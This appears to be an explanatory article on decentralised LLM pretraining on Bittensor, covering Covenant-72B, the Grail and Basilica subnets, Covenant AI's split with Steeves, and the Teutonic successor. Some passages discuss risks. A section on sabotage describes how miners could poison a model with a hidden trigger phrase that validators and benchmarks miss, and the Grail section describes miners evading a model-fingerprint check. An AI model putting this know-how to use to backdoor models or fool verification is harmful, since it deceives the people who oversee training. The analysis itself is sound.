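In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Jack Clark called the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would lose influence if the approach succeeded. He thinks distributed training could change the "political economy" of AI by moving the frontier from a few companies with huge computing resources to a federation of smaller contributors. Distributed training would first have to catch up, since Clark estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He can imagine models trained this way running on people's own devices while proprietary models dominate the cloud.

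Adding more miners won't easily close that gap. Each miner downloads every selected contribution, so with 200 contributors each would download about 400 gigabytes per round. Training also became less effective with more workers in the SparseLoCo experiments, where the loss rose from 2.70 with 8 workers to 2.74 with 16 and 2.77 with 32. Each miner also has to hold the entire model, although *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for several smaller machines to share one copy. For now, the method lets about twenty operators pool as much hardware as a single well-funded start-up could rent, which is useful to them but doesn't threaten the largest labs.

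### Could miners train for the score instead of the model?

*Permissionless Scaling*, a blog post drafted with AI help, raises the objection that miners may aim for whatever the validator accepts instead of what improves the model. AI systems do something similar when they exploit flaws in a test to get a high score.

Gauntlet handles this fairly well because it rewards miners for lowering the loss, which is the purpose of pretraining. As long as miners can't predict which text the validator will use, the easiest way to score well is to improve the model. The benchmark results also suggest that any gaming did little damage.

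Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out. *Permissionless Scaling* points out that anonymous miners face no legal or reputational consequences for poisoning a model. A miner could send updates that lower the loss on ordinary web text while training the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, and the validator would score them well. Rescaling kept any single update from dominating a round, but a patient saboteur could contribute to hundreds of rounds. The benchmarks in *Covenant-72B* wouldn't detect such a hidden trigger.

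## Why did Templar become Covenant AI, and why did it leave Bittensor?

The team changed its name because it had begun running more than one project. During 2025 it added two Bittensor subnets, Basilica for renting out computers and Grail for the later stages of training. The pretraining project on Subnet 3 kept the name Templar, and Covenant AI became the name of the organisation running all three.

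Templar probably became Covenant AI between June and mid-November 2025. According to *Sam Dare*, an entry in the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, Dare gave an interview about Templar on 4 June and one about Covenant and its three subnets on 17 November. Templar Research explained the new name in its post on the first 72B checkpoint, which came out after the run began on 12 September and before the NeurIPS conference that December. The IQ.wiki entry gives January 2024 as the date Dare founded Covenant AI, but the later date seems more reliable, because January 2024 is nine months before Templar registered its subnet and the entry also swaps the subnet numbers of Grail and Basilica.

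### Basilica and Grail

Basilica, on Subnet 39, was a GPU marketplace. Dare thought Bittensor's other computing subnets overpaid miners for staying online and then sold the computing too cheaply. In the November interview, which TAO Daily's *Sam Discusses Covenant’s Decentralized AI Stack on Hash Rate Pod* summarises, he explained that Basilica would pay miners only if they undercut centralised providers. Otherwise it would burn (destroy) their reward tokens.

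Grail, on Subnet 81, did post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a more useful one. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a training program makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing. Templar Research's *grail-v0* cites one project where it took roughly four times as much as the training. So Grail paid miners to generate attempts, and a single central trainer updated the model. Grail's first version trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

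A Grail miner could save money by generating attempts with a smaller model. To prevent this, miners had to send a 4-byte fingerprint of the correct model's internal state at certain points in the text, and validators compared it with their own. A random guess had about a 1 in 600 chance of passing at one point. Validators checked 16 points, so the chance of guessing them all was

(201 / 121,921)^16 ≈ 2^−148

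Miners got around this. Some wrote the text with a small model and then ran it through the correct one to get valid fingerprints. Others put hints about the answer in the first few words. The team responded by checking how likely the correct model was to choose each word, since text from another model tends to contain more words that the correct model was unlikely to choose.

### From open participation to paid training

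According to Lidin and colleagues, the team's main aim in May 2025 was to make open participation work. TAO Times reported that the team next hoped to train models with more than 70 billion parameters and become a platform for other developers.

By autumn the goal was "producing models competitive with centralized labs", as Templar Research put it. In the November interview, Dare added a business plan in which Covenant AI would sell custom pretraining after a year of research, and Templar would spend all the revenue on buying back its own alpha token. He also estimated that the system was at about 60% of the capability of frontier models. TAO Daily's summary gives no measure for this, so the figure is hard to interpret.

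School of Crypto wrote in *Covenant AI*, an article for TAO Daily, that Dare was discussing paid training with companies, universities and government agencies, but the article names no clients. One selling point was that a drug company or an intelligence agency could have its own model without sending secret data to OpenAI or Anthropic. This doesn't fit well with Templar's design, because miners need the training text, and its miners were anonymous strangers. A client could have run the same software on machines it trusted, but then it wouldn't have needed the open network.

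The team also wanted to let in people with ordinary hardware, whom the 72B run had excluded by requiring eight data-centre GPUs. TAO Daily's *TGIF #20*, a summary of one of the team's weekly broadcasts, describes a plan for consumer GPUs and even MacBooks to help train models of 70 billion parameters or more. The later *TGIF #26* probably dates from early 2026, since the chat version of the 72B model was almost finished. By then the team was emphasising clusters of mixed hardware "rather than competing directly with centralized giants". This goal is more modest than the autumn one, although the wording may be TAO Daily's.

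### Dare's argument about who controls AI

IQ.wiki quotes and paraphrases Dare's case for the project. He argued that training a model from scratch costs so much that a few companies are forming an "AI oligopoly". Other people can use or adapt those companies' models, but they can't make replacements. He thought free models didn't solve this, because a company that gives its models away can change its mind, and "the soil can be salted at any time". He called decentralised training "humanity's last stand" and wanted countries and communities to pool their computers to train their own models.

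A company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so the danger he describes concerns future models, though it is still a reasonable worry. But Covenant AI also depended on an outside supplier, Bittensor, whose emissions paid its miners. The team could lose those emissions if the people running the network, or the traders buying its tokens, turned against it.

### The break with Steeves

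Late on 9 April 2026, US time, Dare announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. It was already 10 April in Europe, and some accounts use that date. He called the promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie" and Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", as The Block reported that night. He accused Steeves of four acts. Steeves replied to each accusation the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) and TAO Daily both covered his answers.

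| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets. | He had no power to do so. He sold some of his alpha tokens because the three subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their rewards. |
| He removed the team's moderation rights in its own channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator. |
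| He publicly deprecated the team's projects, meaning he declared them obsolete. | He wasn't sure what this meant. Dare had deprecated his own Discord channel. |
| He used large, visible token sales as pressure during disputes. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he had the same right to trade as anyone else. |

Steeves therefore admits that he sold tokens and restricted Dare's moderation, but the two men disagree about how much he sold and why. The deprecation charge is the weakest because the news coverage doesn't identify anything he allegedly deprecated beyond the one channel.

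The best evidence on the motive comes from Siam Kidd, a supporter of Steeves who manages investments at a fund focused on Bittensor. In CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits*, Kidd said that Dare began deleting critical messages on Discord, Steeves stopped him, the quarrel escalated, and Steeves sold some of his alpha. Kidd wanted to show that the dispute was petty and that Steeves wasn't seeking power. But if Kidd has the order right, Steeves sold during a personal argument, which is close to what Dare alleged.

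Steeves may also have sold because the subnets had stopped working, as he says. Basilica's burning of rewards is poor evidence that it had stopped working, because it was designed to burn them when miners were too expensive. Fish, a subnet owner who took Steeves's side, put the sales at about 5% of Steeves's holdings. Steeves gave them as a percentage of his original investment, so the two percentages don't show how many tokens he sold.

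### How selling tokens reduces emissions

Each subnet has a pool of TAO and alpha, and traders swap one for the other. In the simplest kind of pool, every trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged:

TAO × alpha = constant

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 TAO and 100,000 alpha, so one alpha costs 0.01 TAO. Someone sells 10,000 alpha into it. The pool now has 110,000 alpha, and its TAO must fall to 909 to keep the product the same. The seller receives 91 TAO, and the price of alpha drops by 17%.

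A subnet's emissions depend on how much TAO it attracts, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025), the blog of a company that sells blockchain infrastructure. A sale like this therefore tends to reduce the subnet's income. Anyone with a lot of alpha can make such a sale without special access.

So Steeves could have reduced Covenant AI's emissions but not suspended them, and "suspended" was probably the wrong word. He still had unusual influence, because few people held enough alpha to matter and other traders were likely to notice when the network's co-founder sold. Steeves acknowledged that "visibility is impossible to avoid in my position".

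### What the triumvirate controls

Dare's broader complaint was about the triumvirate, the three people who approve changes to Bittensor. Dare was right that this arrangement isn't decentralised control. Any two of the three can approve a change. They hold the keys to "sudo", the network's administrator access, which lets them replace the software that runs the blockchain and change the protocol, as Bittensor's *Governance* explains. All three keys belong to the OpenTensor Foundation, which Steeves launched, and token holders have no vote on the blockchain.

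It is less certain whether Steeves personally controls the triumvirate, a charge he didn't answer. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it described as leaked documents and blockchain records. According to Unchained, a crypto news outlet, the site's central claim was that 38 of 41 network upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders signed within minutes. That would make Steeves the dominant figure by far. The others might still have had a say, since they could have discussed the upgrades privately beforehand, and the claim doesn't connect any upgrade to the dispute with Covenant AI.

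Dare must have known most of this for years, because he was the foundation's blockchain lead before he started Templar. He still built three subnets on the network. The quarrel with Steeves explains why he left in April 2026 better than Bittensor's structure does, though the structure was a good reason to distrust the network.

### Protest or cash-out?

Around the time of the announcement, Dare sold alpha tokens from all three subnets for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. TAO Daily found two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. TAO's price fell 16% within two hours, from $338 to $285. It then rose to $294 before falling to about $262.

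Holders of the subnets' own tokens lost much more. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reports that Grail's token fell 68%, Basilica's 62% and Templar's 57.5%.

Critics called the departure a "rug pull", crypto slang for a founder who attracts investors, sells and disappears. The timing supported the accusation. *Breaking of the Covenant*, a hostile account by macrozack in a Bittensor newsletter, says the 72B model had lifted the total value of Templar's token from $20 million to $100 million. Dare gave his community no warning. CryptoSlate also describes a video that purportedly shows him saying he wanted to "make a couple million dollars and leave". Five months before leaving, he had promised that revenue would go towards buying the token back.

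CryptoSlate says he sold before the announcement, which would mean the buyers didn't know the team was leaving. TAO Daily says only that the transfers took place within hours of the announcement, and in one passage puts the sale afterward.

In Dare's defence, anyone about to abandon three subnets would expect their tokens to collapse and would have a strong reason to sell. His criticism of Bittensor's governance was also largely sound, and TAO Daily noted that even some of his harshest critics thought it had some validity. But he didn't need to surprise his investors. He could have published the same criticism and announced the sale in advance, though he would have received a lower price. Instead, he left other people to bear most of the loss.

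### Teutonic

Steeves restarted Subnet 3 within four days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* describes the new rules, under which miners compete to improve one model, the "king". To replace the king, a model must have the same architecture and get a lower loss on 10,000 samples of text. The miner whose model is king receives all of the miners' rewards until another model replaces it.

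Steeves considered Templar's mechanism too limited because it "forced everyone onto the same hardware". This is a bit unfair, because Templar accepted equivalent machines and let miners improve their code. But its fixed rounds favoured miners with similar equipment, while Teutonic's miners can train on any hardware for as long as they like.

The new design resembles the old contest on Subnet 9, which Macrocosmos had replaced with shared training. Each challenger can start from the current king, so improvements accumulate. But each miner again needs enough hardware to train the whole model alone, which makes Steeves's stated goal of training a trillion-parameter model very hard to reach. In *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), BlockEden.xyz expected that run in the second half of May.

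Teutonic produced much smaller models. It started with a 0.9-billion-parameter model, and TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported in April that it had moved on to 3.3 billion. Later that spring Steeves announced a 24-billion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. The main release so far is Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which actually has 8.6 billion parameters. It came out of a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, in which challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels.

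To check that a challenger's advantage in a duel wasn't luck, the validator measured both models' loss on the same passages and took the differences. It then drew 10,000 random samples from those differences to find a cautious lower estimate of the average improvement. The challenger won only if that estimate was above a threshold, 0.0015 by default.

Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven benchmarks with about an eighth of the parameters. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points higher than Covenant-72B, and lost only on HellaSwag. The result is impressive for a small model, but it is little evidence of which training system is better, because Teutonic's miners chose their own data and could have used text written by stronger models. Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets used in the contest or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. It also left out the tokenizer,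 which converts text into tokens, so other people can't properly run the model from the published files alone.

In August, greyAll posted *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a possible successor with 110 billion parameters set to random values, ready for miners to begin training. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a finished version or of the trillion-parameter run.

### Could another founder do the same?

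Dare kept the owner key to Subnet 3 when he left. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* points out that a subnet's owner receives 18% of its emissions even after they stop working on it. Steeves asked people not to buy the subnet's token until somebody resolved this. The episode is weak evidence that Steeves could not do whatever he liked on Bittensor, although he may have been able to take the key and chosen not to.

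Steeves's answer was to let subnets change owners. Under the "conviction" system, people lock up alpha tokens, and their conviction grows with the amount and the time. Whoever has the most conviction can take over the subnet. Investors would also see an owner unlocking tokens before a sale. Steeves presented the idea on the night Dare left, but *BIT-0011* (gztensor, 2025) had put a version up for discussion the previous July. BlockEden.xyz repeats a report that Dare drafted it. The text was mostly copied from an earlier code proposal, so someone other than gztensor may have written it.

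The system would make a sudden exit harder, but it would give control to whoever could afford to lock the most tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* says takeovers would apply to subnets more than a year old once conviction reached 10%, and that enabling them would require a separate sudo command. At the end of May, people had locked 4.58 million alpha tokens across 14 subnets, but the takeover rule was still inactive, according to the blog TAO Outsider.

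Bittensor's developers also planned to replace the triumvirate's unchecked use of sudo with a two-stage approval process. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated on 3 August 2026, still listed the new process as undeployed, so the arrangement Dare had complained about was apparently still in place four months after he left.

### Where the team went

Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere and announce new projects soon. None appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

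Some people connected to Templar may have joined OpenAgents, a company that pays contributors in bitcoin for the use of their computers. OpenAgents said in *OAPN #3*, a podcast episode subtitled "Templar Merge", that some of the "distributed training talent connected to Templar" had moved towards it. The episode's description doesn't name anyone, and OpenAgents was promoting its own upcoming training run at the time.
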